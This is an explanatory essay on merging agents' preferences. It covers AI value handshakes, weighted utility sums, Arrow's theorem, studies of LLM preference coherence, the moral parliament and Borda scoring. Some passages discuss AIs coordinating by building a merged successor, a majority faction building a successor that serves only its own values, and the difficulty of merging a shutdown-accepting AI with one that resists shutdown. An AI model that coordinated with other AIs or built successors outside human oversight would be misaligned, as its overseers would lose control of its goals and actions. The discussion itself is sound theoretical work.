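# Moral parliaments, voting rules and bargaining as ways to merge agents that lack cardinal utilities

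## Why agents without cardinal utilities cannot simply average their values

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining several parties' preferences into one ranking or decision. Economists and political scientists study it as social choice theory, mostly for voters and citizens. Moral philosophers have used their results to ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Two artificial intelligence (AI) agents with different goals face the same problem if they prefer a shared policy to a fight, because they must then agree on what the policy should aim at.

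The blogger Scott Alexander called such an agreement a "value handshake" in "The Hour I First Believed", a post of 1 April 2018. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that posting on April Fools' Day gave Alexander some deniability, but it treats the argument as serious. In the passage that LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have built one that wants thumbtacks. War would use up both AIs' resources, expose the loser to destruction and leave the winner vulnerable to third parties. If both can predict who would win, fighting is also unnecessary. They could divide the universe by treaty, but Alexander's more attractive option is for both to rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues the two goals in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning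 the war, the successor would pursue a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. It could put each resource to whichever use suits it best, without trading.

The computer engineer Wei Dai described the mechanism in *trade or merge?* (2008), before it had its name. He compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements, while merged companies avoid some of this but have to keep their managers and staff in line. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they own. Each would only have to check the new AI once, while it was being built.

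### What a weighted sum needs

Write u_A(x) for the number that agent A's utility function assigns to outcome x, and u_B(x) for agent B's. With weights w_A and w_B, the merged agent picks the outcome with the highest value of

U(x) = w_A · u_A(x) + w_B · u_B(x).

Suppose the paperclip agent has weight 0.6 and the thumbtack agent 0.4, and there are three options: all paperclips, half and half, or all thumbtacks. The paperclip agent ranks them in that order and the thumbtack agent in the reverse order. The table gives the weighted sums for three ways of assigning numbers to these rankings.

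| Utilities, in the order of the columns | All paperclips | Half and half | All thumbtacks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 8, 0; B: 0, 5, 10 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | Half and half |
| A: 10, 3, 0; B: 0, 5, 10 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | All paperclips |
| A: 10, 8, 0; B: 0, 50, 100 | 6.0 | 24.8 | 40.0 | All thumbtacks |

Only the paperclip agent's middle number changes between the first row and the second. Its ranking stays the same, but the winner changes. If the agent has only *ordinal preferences*, a ranking of options with no measure of how much better one is than another, then 8 and 3 describe it equally well and the weighted sum has no definite answer. The agent needs a *cardinal utility*, a scale on which the relative sizes of differences between options are meaningful. Temperature scales have this property. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the larger of two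 temperature rises in Celsius is also the larger in Fahrenheit.

The usual way to obtain such a scale is to look at choices between *lotteries*, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. An 8 for half and half means that the paperclip agent is indifferent between half and half for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of all paperclips and a 20% chance of all thumbtacks. A 3 means that a 30% chance of all paperclips would already be enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this procedure works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses as a test of language models:

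- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

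An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some function u. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, since any two versions of it differ only by a positive affine transformation, u' = k·u + c with k > 0 (*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 2026).

The axioms don't relate one agent's unit of utility to another's, which causes the problem in the third row of the table. Multiplying all the thumbtack agent's numbers by ten only changes the unit, but that agent then gets the whole universe. *Comparability* is the further condition that one agent's unit of utility can be compared with another's.

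There are therefore three cases to distinguish. The philosopher Christian List defines each in *Social Choice Theory* by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them.

| Case | Permitted change to each agent's numbers | Does the weighted sum give a stable answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal only | Any increasing transformation, a different one for each agent | No |
| Cardinal, not comparable | a_i·u_i + b_i, with each agent's own a_i above zero | No |
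| Cardinal and comparable | a·u_i + b_i, with the same a above zero for all | Yes |

In the last case, the changes multiply every weighted sum by *a* and add the same constant to each, so the options stay in the same order.

The first two cases also fall under Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Any rule for merging rankings of three or more options must violate at least one of the theorem's five conditions: the rule must handle every possible set of preferences, always produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only the parties' evaluations of those two, and give no single party dictatorial power. Amartya Sen showed in 1970, as List reports, that cardinal utilities do not help if they cannot be compared between parties. If their units are comparable, the utilitarian sum meets all five conditions.

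Two agents with cardinal but incomparable utilities can negotiate an exchange rate between their units and use it to set the weights in an average, an option a detached observer doesn't have. Agents that only rank outcomes can't do this, because a ranking has no units to convert.

Agents may refuse to merge even when the sum of their utilities is well defined. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) imagines an AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise. A second AI has the same threshold for staples. A successor that maximises the sum will pursue only the goal that is slightly likelier to succeed, so the AI with the other goal, foreseeing this, refuses to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an expected-utility maximiser never values a coin toss between two outcomes above the better of them. Differing beliefs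 can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second case, two AIs each assign 90% probability to a different combination for a safe. The contents are worth 3 units, and trying a combination uses up 2. Each AI alone expects 2.7 units from its combination and would try it. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination 45%, expects 1.35 units and leaves the safe shut. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals but may not suit agents that have to represent groups.

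### Why an AI agent might have no utility function

Dai's proposal assumes that the agents have utility functions to average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 question on the forum LessWrong, objects that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them the proposal is not much better than telling humans to merge their utility functions.

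Experiments on large language models (LLMs) have had mixed results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average. But when the researchers offered a model one of its highly ranked outcomes as a prize for good writing, blind judges preferred its work to work done for a low-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time, which is chance level. When they simply urged a model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of comparisons. A merger partner cares about the preferences that govern what an agent does, and those may not be the ones it reports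 in a questionnaire.

Other tests do not find a stable ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, across 12 sets of comparisons each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking by a lenient standard, which required the model to side with the ranking at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the standard was raised to nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the outcome in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging all of a model's answers still produced a tidy ranking for four of the five models, so studies that report only averages could miss this inconsistency. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their choices more consistent.

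*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines the form this inconsistency takes in seven models. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across nearly all models and tasks, a single ranking plus random noise could not account for such cycles, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the choices better. If this description is right, a single LLM already has several rankings to aggregate before it bargains with other agents.

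Asking agents for numbers directly does not solve the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on questions such as how much a given person would pay for a flight or a hotel, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because these questions were about other people's preferences, the results are weaker evidence about the models' own.

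Designers may also leave out a standard utility function on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for layered ("lexicographic") utilities in an assistant that must be useful but still accept shutdown. Obeying a shutdown instruction then outranks any amount of other value, which breaks the continuity axiom. However, Dai's essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets humans switch it off probably could not merge with one that does not.

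Dai's first reply to the LessWrong question is that agents may acquire a utility function, or some other stable and explicit representation of their values, as they improve themselves, because it protects them against manipulation and drift and makes coordination easier. The standard supporting argument is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up where it started, but poorer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a dispute over whether agents with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. Johan Gustafsson argues that they can, and then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms of expected utility theory. Sami Petersen answers with a choice rule that makes such agents immune to money pumps. If Petersen is right, self-improvement could remove an agent's cyclic preferences and still leave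 it without a utility function.

Dai's second reply needs no utility functions. AIs can negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. Dai expects this to take far fewer resources and be far more effective than the nearest human equivalent, which is perhaps having and raising children together. The reply seems sound, but it leaves open how the parties would find the compromise when some of them can offer only a ranking.

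### The same problem inside one mind

Philosophers have worked on that question for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that protect children from malaria. She knows all the relevant facts but not what she ought to do, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. She has some credence (degree of belief) in each of several moral theories, and each theory orders her options by *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. She has to reach one decision from these several orderings. MacAskill and colleagues observe that this problem has the same formal structure as social choice, and the comparison extends to merging agents.

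| Social choice | Moral uncertainty | Merging AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Moral theories | Agents |
| Number of votes | Credence in the theory | Bargaining power |
| Voters' preferences | Choiceworthiness orderings | Agents' preferences |
| Weighted utilitarian sum | Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Weighted sum of utility functions |

The last column is an analogy. The rules were designed for one person weighing several theories, so once the rules are clear, we need to test separately whether they also work among rival agents.

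The three cases carry over to moral theories. A utilitarianism that maximises expected wellbeing is cardinal. If saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two others, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from one to two. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is only ordinal. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Continuity would require some gamble between failing to help and committing murder to be exactly as bad as lying, and on their reading Kant's theory has no such gamble. Comparability between theories can also fail. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and it is not obvious which theory has more at stake.

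Because of these gaps, James Hudson concluded that hedging between theories was impossible, and Edward Gracely that one should act on the most likely theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the right rule depends on how much information the theories provide, and they start from three candidate rules.

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) means multiplying each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adding the results and choosing the option with the highest total. It requires cardinal and comparable theories, so any credence in a theory like Kant's makes the calculation impossible.

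*My Favourite Theory* means doing whatever the theory with the highest credence recommends. It works even when theories only rank the options. But suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, then learns that the 60% is split evenly between two slightly different versions of utilitarianism. The rival now has the highest credence, so they would have to follow it instead.

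Under *My Favourite Option*, an agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. Splitting a theory in two therefore doesn't change the choice, but an option that every theory ranks a close second can never be chosen.

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both ignore how a theory ranks the options below its best. Two other proposals use that information without requiring cardinal utilities. A moral parliament has delegates negotiate, and the Borda rule turns rankings into points.

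## The moral parliament: delegates, negotiation and a lottery over votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), based on joint work with Toby Ord. Bostrom doubted that a person unsure about ethics could just apply expected utility theory. Many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility, and those that accept it may maximise different things. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might raise total happiness by 5 units and lower average happiness by 2. Someone unsure whether total or average happiness matters has no obvious way to compare the 5 with the 2.

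Bostrom suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the few that matter most to them, so the person donates part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise lives selfishly. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first formal statement of it.

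### From credences to a decision

The procedure first assigns delegates to theories in proportion to credence. In a parliament of 100, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point, and credences with fractions of a percent need a larger parliament. Delegates vote as individuals, so splitting a theory into variants that agree about the choice at hand does not change the vote totals. The model therefore avoids the splitting problem of My Favourite Theory.

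The parliament votes on questions called motions. A motion could concern tonight's dinner, dinners in general, or every choice the person will ever make. Wider motions leave more room for compromise but make it harder to work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense and suggest that the parliament should meet when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined.

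The delegates negotiate before voting. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options to a motion, or agree to vote for a compromise. Bostrom also wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates, but admitted he had no full specification of it. His comment is quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong thread that tried to make the model precise.

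Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion. Under *proportional chances voting*, the rule Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because, after negotiation, the ballot drawn may well be a vote for a compromise.

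### Why small parties count

A party with 51 of the 100 delegates can ignore everyone else under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. Under proportional chances, each delegate's vote, including one from the smallest party, adds one percentage point to the chance that the option it supports wins. Newberry and Ord argue that this gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities.

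*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) illustrates the incentive to compromise. Six members of a committee of ten favour option A, four favour option B, and all ten like option C almost as much as their favourite. Under majority rule, the six have no reason to consider C. But if one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, they face a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, and would rather have C for certain.

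Suppose each member scores their favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and C at 0.8. The lottery is worth 0.6 to each of the six and 0.4 to each of the four, while C is worth 0.8 to everyone. With a split of nine to one, each of the nine would expect 0.9 from the lottery, so they would refuse to adopt C outright. But one of them could offer to vote for C if the lone dissenter did the same. This trade would raise the expected score of each of the nine from 0.9 to 0.96 and the dissenter's from 0.1 to 0.16.

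These gains depend on both sides keeping the deal. If only one member switches from A to C, that member moves 10% of the probability from an option they value at 1 to one they value at 0.8, and loses 0.02. For this reason Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, argue that a random ballot alone gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals but don't say what would make a delegate keep one.

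Heitzig and Simmons solve the problem without binding contracts by giving each voter two ballots. If every "consensus" ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn "fall-back" ballot decides. A voter who breaks the consensus loses the others' concessions, because the lottery then decides the outcome. Voters also do best to name their true favourite on the fall-back ballot. This version needs unanimity, which is hard to reach in a parliament with many theories, so Heitzig and colleagues also designed a rule for partial consensus. Under that rule, voters make their support for a compromise conditional on enough support from others.

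### A lottery that never takes place

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate rejects. It also lowers average satisfaction. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, gives the case of three voters, two of whom prefer a to b. Majority rule satisfies two-thirds of them, while the proportional lottery satisfies five-ninths on average.

In Bostrom's "extra trick", the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes is adopted. Newberry and Ord keep it. They acknowledge that real members of parliament would discover the trick, at least over time, but the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so the person imagining them can stipulate that they don't know about it.

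The trick works well in the committee split six to four. All ten members agree on C because they fear the lottery, and C then wins the actual count. The lone dissenter in the nine-to-one committee does worse. After the deal, A has eight votes and C two, so A wins and the dissenter gains nothing from the apparent rise from 0.1 to 0.16. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* noticed that, in general, a small enough minority can never get its option through and never finds out. On a single motion, a small party gains only if the compromise it negotiates gets more votes than any other option.

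### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least. Her credence is split between four views, which gives a parliament of 100 with these parties:

| Party | Delegates | What it holds | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
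| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Pigs count too, clams hardly at all | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | All animals count, including clams | Lentil curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine, lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, because Human Welfare has the highest credence. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry, as MEC probably would. Three parties strongly oppose the pork pie and would bargain against it, Animal Welfare would bargain against the linguine, and no party strongly objects to the curry.

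They do not derive this result. They say the example has too little structure for a formal verdict, and they rely on "plausible assumptions" about how strongly each party objects to each dish. They also leave out what the parties would offer each other, which affects whether the curry wins. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its delegates would prefer any lottery that gives another dish some chance over the certainty of curry. Vertebrate Welfare prefers linguine to curry, and Animal Welfare's ten delegates have little to offer in return for its votes, since they would vote for the curry anyway. The curry could win if the delegates could repay favours on other motions, or if someone proposed a fourth dish to be served alongside it. If dinner is the only business, the case for the curry is much weaker.

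Without such payments, the outcome depends on the 20 No Pork delegates, who have no stated preference between linguine and curry. If every other party votes for its favourite, the count is as follows.

| No Pork votes for | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguine | 40 | 50 | 10 | Linguine |
| Half each | 40 | 40 | 20 | Tie |
| Lentil curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | Pork pie |

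Animal Welfare has good reason to persuade No Pork to vote for the curry, and No Pork loses nothing by agreeing. That produces the last row, in which the parliament serves pork pie even though 60 of its 100 delegates consider it wrong.

### Objections to deceiving the delegates

The last row illustrates a wider objection to the imagined lottery. Suppose that, according to most theories, it is very important to avoid option X and matters little which of several acceptable alternatives the person takes, though each theory slightly favours a different one. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, those opposed to X would unite behind one alternative. Because they expect a lottery, they have no reason to do so, since moving votes from one acceptable option to another leaves X's chance unchanged. They scatter their votes, and X can get the most votes and win with the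 support of one fairly small party.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* contains several replies. The simplest is to allow only motions with two options, so that opponents of X cannot split their votes. Another is to use approval voting, in which delegates may support as many options as they like. A third keeps the long list of options but eliminates one at a time. Delegates forget each round before the next, and still believe each time that this is the only vote and that a lottery will decide it. In Kira's case, the first round would remove the linguine or the curry, and the opponents of pork could then unite behind the other. The contributor who suggested this expected it to have disadvantages. It requires the strange assumption that delegates forget their votes but perhaps remember their agreements.

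Another exchange in the thread concerns a person with one decision left to make, perhaps on their deathbed. Under one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B. Under a second, slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. The first theory's delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. One contributor suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Another suggested adding dummy bills, which the delegates believe are real but which will never take effect. The first theory's delegates could then give up their votes on the dummy bills in return for B. The same trick could get Kira her lentil curry, though it requires the delegates to hold a second false belief.

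The thread also discusses proposals that would change the parliament itself. Participants in two workshops had considered an AI that combines several value systems in something like a parliament and is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that serves only the majority's values, and the participants had found no voting system that reliably prevented this. One contributor replied that delegates who believe the lottery is real have a reason to agree in advance never to vote for such proposals, since any of them might be the one excluded. The contributor conceded that some delegates would refuse to agree, hoping to exclude their opponents first.

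### The case against maximising expected choiceworthiness

Newberry and Ord consider MEC the main rival to their approach. They argue first that the parliament, unlike MEC, needs no exchange rate between the theories' units of choiceworthiness. Credence alone determines how many delegates each theory gets, and the delegates decide where to use their influence.

The second argument concerns *fanaticism*, the tendency of theories with enormous stakes to dominate the decision however improbable they are. In their example, a theory holds that killing any animal, even the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who gives this theory a tiny credence and follows MEC might have to organise their whole life around not killing insects. In the parliament, the theory gets only a tiny number of delegates, however high the stakes it assigns to each issue.

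Their third argument is that MEC tends to choose extreme options over compromises. Suppose theory T1 gives option A a choiceworthiness of 10 and option B a 1, while T2 gives A a 1 and B a 10. A third option, C, gets 5 from both. Let λ be the weight that MEC gives T1, after combining credence with the exchange rate between the theories. Then A scores 1 + 9λ, B scores 10 − 9λ and C scores 5. A or B always scores at least 5.5, so MEC never chooses C. If both theories gave C a 6, MEC would choose it, but only for values of λ between 4/9 and 5/9. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that an option acceptable to both theories is better than one that is barely conscionable according to one of them, and they argue that a parliament can reach such compromises.

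This holds for the second version of C. Let T1 have 70 delegates and T2 have 30, each ranking lotteries by expected choiceworthiness. If they all vote for their favourites, T1's delegates expect 7.3 and T2's expect 3.7. Under a deal in which 30 delegates from each side vote for C instead, A gets 40 votes and C gets 60. The delegates believe a lottery over these votes will decide the outcome, so T1's delegates now expect 7.6 and T2's expect 4.0. Both sides accept the deal, and C wins the actual count, whereas MEC with λ = 0.7 would have chosen A. Because no lottery takes place, T1's delegates end up with 6, less than the 7.3 they expected without a deal.

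The parliament cannot reach the first version of C in this way. Every lottery between A and B gives the two theories 11 points in total, and C gives them only 10, so any shift of votes to C leaves at least one theory worse off. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament can choose options like C. The version they prefer does so only if the delegates are more risk-averse than maximizing expected choiceworthiness allows, or can compensate each other on other motions.

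Newberry and Ord describe their model as a "family of possible solutions", whose members differ in their voting methods and rules for setting motions. Most of its rivals belong to the same family. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, and MEC is one in which honest delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no bargaining. There is no accepted best political system to copy, and Newberry and Ord suspect that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also accept that the parliament's choices can be inconsistent from one decision to the next.

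### What the delegates have to know

The parliament doesn't require comparisons between theories, but its delegates still have to compare lotteries. In the committee of ten, a member who favours A ranks A first, C second and B third. This ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether to accept C, because the member has to compare C for certain with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, give the example of an agent who prefers a to b and b to c, and must choose between b for certain and an equal chance of all three. If the agent's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0.2 and 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.4 and b has a utility of only 0.2. If they are 1, 0.8 and 0, the lottery is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.8. Both sets of utilities fit the ranking. Under *stochastic dominance*,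 the standard test that uses only the ranking, one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high for every set of utilities that fits. Neither option meets that condition here, so the test doesn't rank them.

A delegate can make the comparison if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but then it already has a cardinal utility function. The parliament therefore suits theories or agents whose utilities are cardinal but not comparable with each other's, and does not by itself help those that have only a ranking. If Kant's ethics really has no gamble exactly as bad as a lie, its delegate may be unable to say what a compromise is worth. Brandt has a similar worry about ordinary voters, who often don't know their full preferences over lotteries and may choose utilities arbitrarily when asked.

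Delegates don't always need complete preferences over lotteries. Heitzig and Simmons require only that each voter meet some consistency conditions, have a clear favourite, and be able to judge whether a proposed compromise is better than one benchmark, the lottery over everyone's favourites. An agent might be able to make that comparison without having a utility function. Newberry and Ord's negotiations require more of delegates, because each partial deal gives them a new lottery to assess.

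Caragiannis and colleagues propose a model in which each agent judges a lottery by one of its outcomes. Each agent has a number h, at least 0 and less than 1, that describes its attitude to risk. The agent adds up the probabilities of the outcomes, starting with the worst, and judges the lottery by the first outcome that takes the total above h. In the 60:40 lottery, a delegate who favours A starts with B, which has a probability of 40%. If h is below 0.4, the delegate treats the lottery as B and accepts C. If h is 0.4 or more, the delegate treats it as A and refuses C. For a delegate who favours B, the threshold is 0.6.

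This requires no cardinal utility, but it does require h, which the ranking does not contain. It also breaks the continuity axiom, because such a delegate treats any mixture of A and B as equivalent to one or the other, so no mixture is exactly as good as C. Another drawback is that the quality of the compromise stops mattering, so a cautious delegate accepts a C that is barely better than B as readily as one that is almost as good as A.

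*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion about where a compromise should fall. Suppose one theory ranks B above C above A, and another ranks A above C above B. The best compromise depends on how good C is under each theory, even when the rankings stay the same. If C is 99% as good as the ideal for both, the compromise should be C. If C is only 1% better than the worst outcome for both, a coin toss between A and B makes more sense. If C is 90% of the way from the worst outcome to the best under the first theory and 40% under the second, a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A gives each theory an expected 60%.

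Another contributor tried to work from rankings alone, using Bostrom's utilitarian and egoist. Each ranks six ways of life, which combine donating all, 40% or none of one's income with behaving selflessly or selfishly towards others. The egoist's list is the utilitarian's in reverse. Bostrom's compromise, donating some income and otherwise living selfishly, falls somewhere in the middle of both lists, but the rankings alone provide no basis for choosing it over donating nothing and behaving selflessly. The contributor added that someone could manipulate any method of finding a compromise from these rankings by proposing extra options, such as donating 39.9% and living selfishly.

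## Borda scoring: turning rankings into points

Rankings alone do not settle where a compromise should fall, and the Borda rule is one convention that does. Named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it as the default for someone whose moral theories all rank the options without indicating how much better one is than another.

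The Borda score of option x under theory i is

b_i(x) = (number of options i ranks below x) − (number of options i ranks above x).

Let c_i be the person's credence in theory i or, in a merger, the bargaining power of agent i. The option's total is

S(x) = c_1·b_1(x) + c_2·b_2(x) + … + c_n·b_n(x),

and the option with the highest total wins. Two tied options do not affect each other's scores, so the scores under any one theory sum to zero whether or not it contains ties.

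MacAskill and colleagues apply the rule to the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction and will riot if she acquits, killing several people. If she calls a retrial, a later verdict of innocence is much less likely to cause a riot. Julia splits her credence between three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
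|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia should convict. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and she thinks it is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option. When there are no ties, counting only the options ranked below each option puts them in the same order as the full formula. Conviction gets 35 × 2 = 70 points, a retrial gets 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134, and acquittal gets 34 + 31 × 2 = 96, so the Borda rule selects the retrial.

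Under the full formula, an option's total also equals the sum of its margins in head-to-head votes against all the others. The retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so its total is 30 + 38 = 68.

Compromises do much worse when there are only two parties. For the paperclip and thumbtack agents, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, making only paperclips scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, an even split scores 0, and making only thumbtacks scores −0.4. The paperclip agent gets everything, even if both agents think an even split is almost as good as their favourite outcome. Whenever two rankings are exact opposites, each option's score under one is the negative of its score under the other, so S(x) = (w_A − w_B)·b_A(x), and the stronger party's favourite wins. Bostrom's egoist and utilitarian had opposite rankings, so with 90% credence in egoism, the Borda rule would select donating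 nothing and living selfishly.

If two agents have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a compromise beats the stronger agent's favourite only if the number of places it ranks above that favourite in the weaker agent's ranking is more than 1.5 times the number it ranks below it in the stronger agent's. Both numbers depend on which other options are on the list.

### The case for equal steps

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument for the Borda rule rests on a condition they call Updating Consistency. If a theory ranks x above y, and x also ranks above y overall, then raising one's credence in that theory and lowering all other credences in proportion should not put y ahead of x. The Borda rule meets this condition because x's overall lead over y is the credence-weighted sum of its leads under each theory. Shrinking all the weights in proportion keeps that sum positive, and the extra weight goes to a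 theory under which x leads.

Many respected voting rules fail the equivalent test for elections. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a rule fails if it always elects a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in pairwise majority votes. MacAskill and colleagues report that, among the plausible rules commonly discussed, only *scoring rules* pass. A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking and adds them up. When each theory has a single best option, My Favourite Option is the scoring rule that awards one point for first place and none for any other. To exclude it, MacAskill and colleagues require that each position earn more points than the one below.

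That still leaves many rules. With three options, we can set first place at 1 point and last place at 0, but second place could be worth any number s between them. A condition called Cancellation fixes s. It requires all the options to tie if the person thinks that, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose someone has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, and 50% in a theory with the reverse ranking. Every pair is evenly matched, so all three options must tie. A and C score 0.5 each and B scores s, so s must be 0.5, which gives the Borda rule.

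Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the result holds for any number of options. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out the axioms behind Young's theorem, here in a version for complete rankings that Nitzan and Rubinstein established in 1981:

- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing except the names in the result.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each put a at least as high as b, so does the combined group, and it puts a strictly higher if either group did.
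- Faithfulness: with a single voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Cancellation: if every pairwise vote is tied, all the options tie.

Other conditions also lead to Borda. Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, consider two voters, one who ranks x immediately above y and one who ranks y immediately above x. Balancedness requires the outcome to stay the same if both voters swap the two options. Among scoring rules, only Borda guarantees this for a fixed number of voters. The condition makes the assumption of equal steps easy to see, because one voter's swap of their top two choices must offset the other's swap of their bottom two.

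The Borda rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating the condition that a comparison between two options should use only the voters' evaluations of those two. The economist Eric Maskin proposed a weaker condition, which also lets the comparison depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows that some rules for three options satisfy Maskin's condition while being far from Borda. However, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with four or more options, only unweighted Borda rules satisfy it.

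Cancellation is the most doubtful of these assumptions. In the evenly split example, someone might reasonably choose B, because A and C each have a 50% chance of being the worst option and B is never the worst. MacAskill and colleagues regard this preference as the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion. They reply that they favour risk-neutral MEC when theories are cardinal and comparable, so they should be risk-neutral here too.

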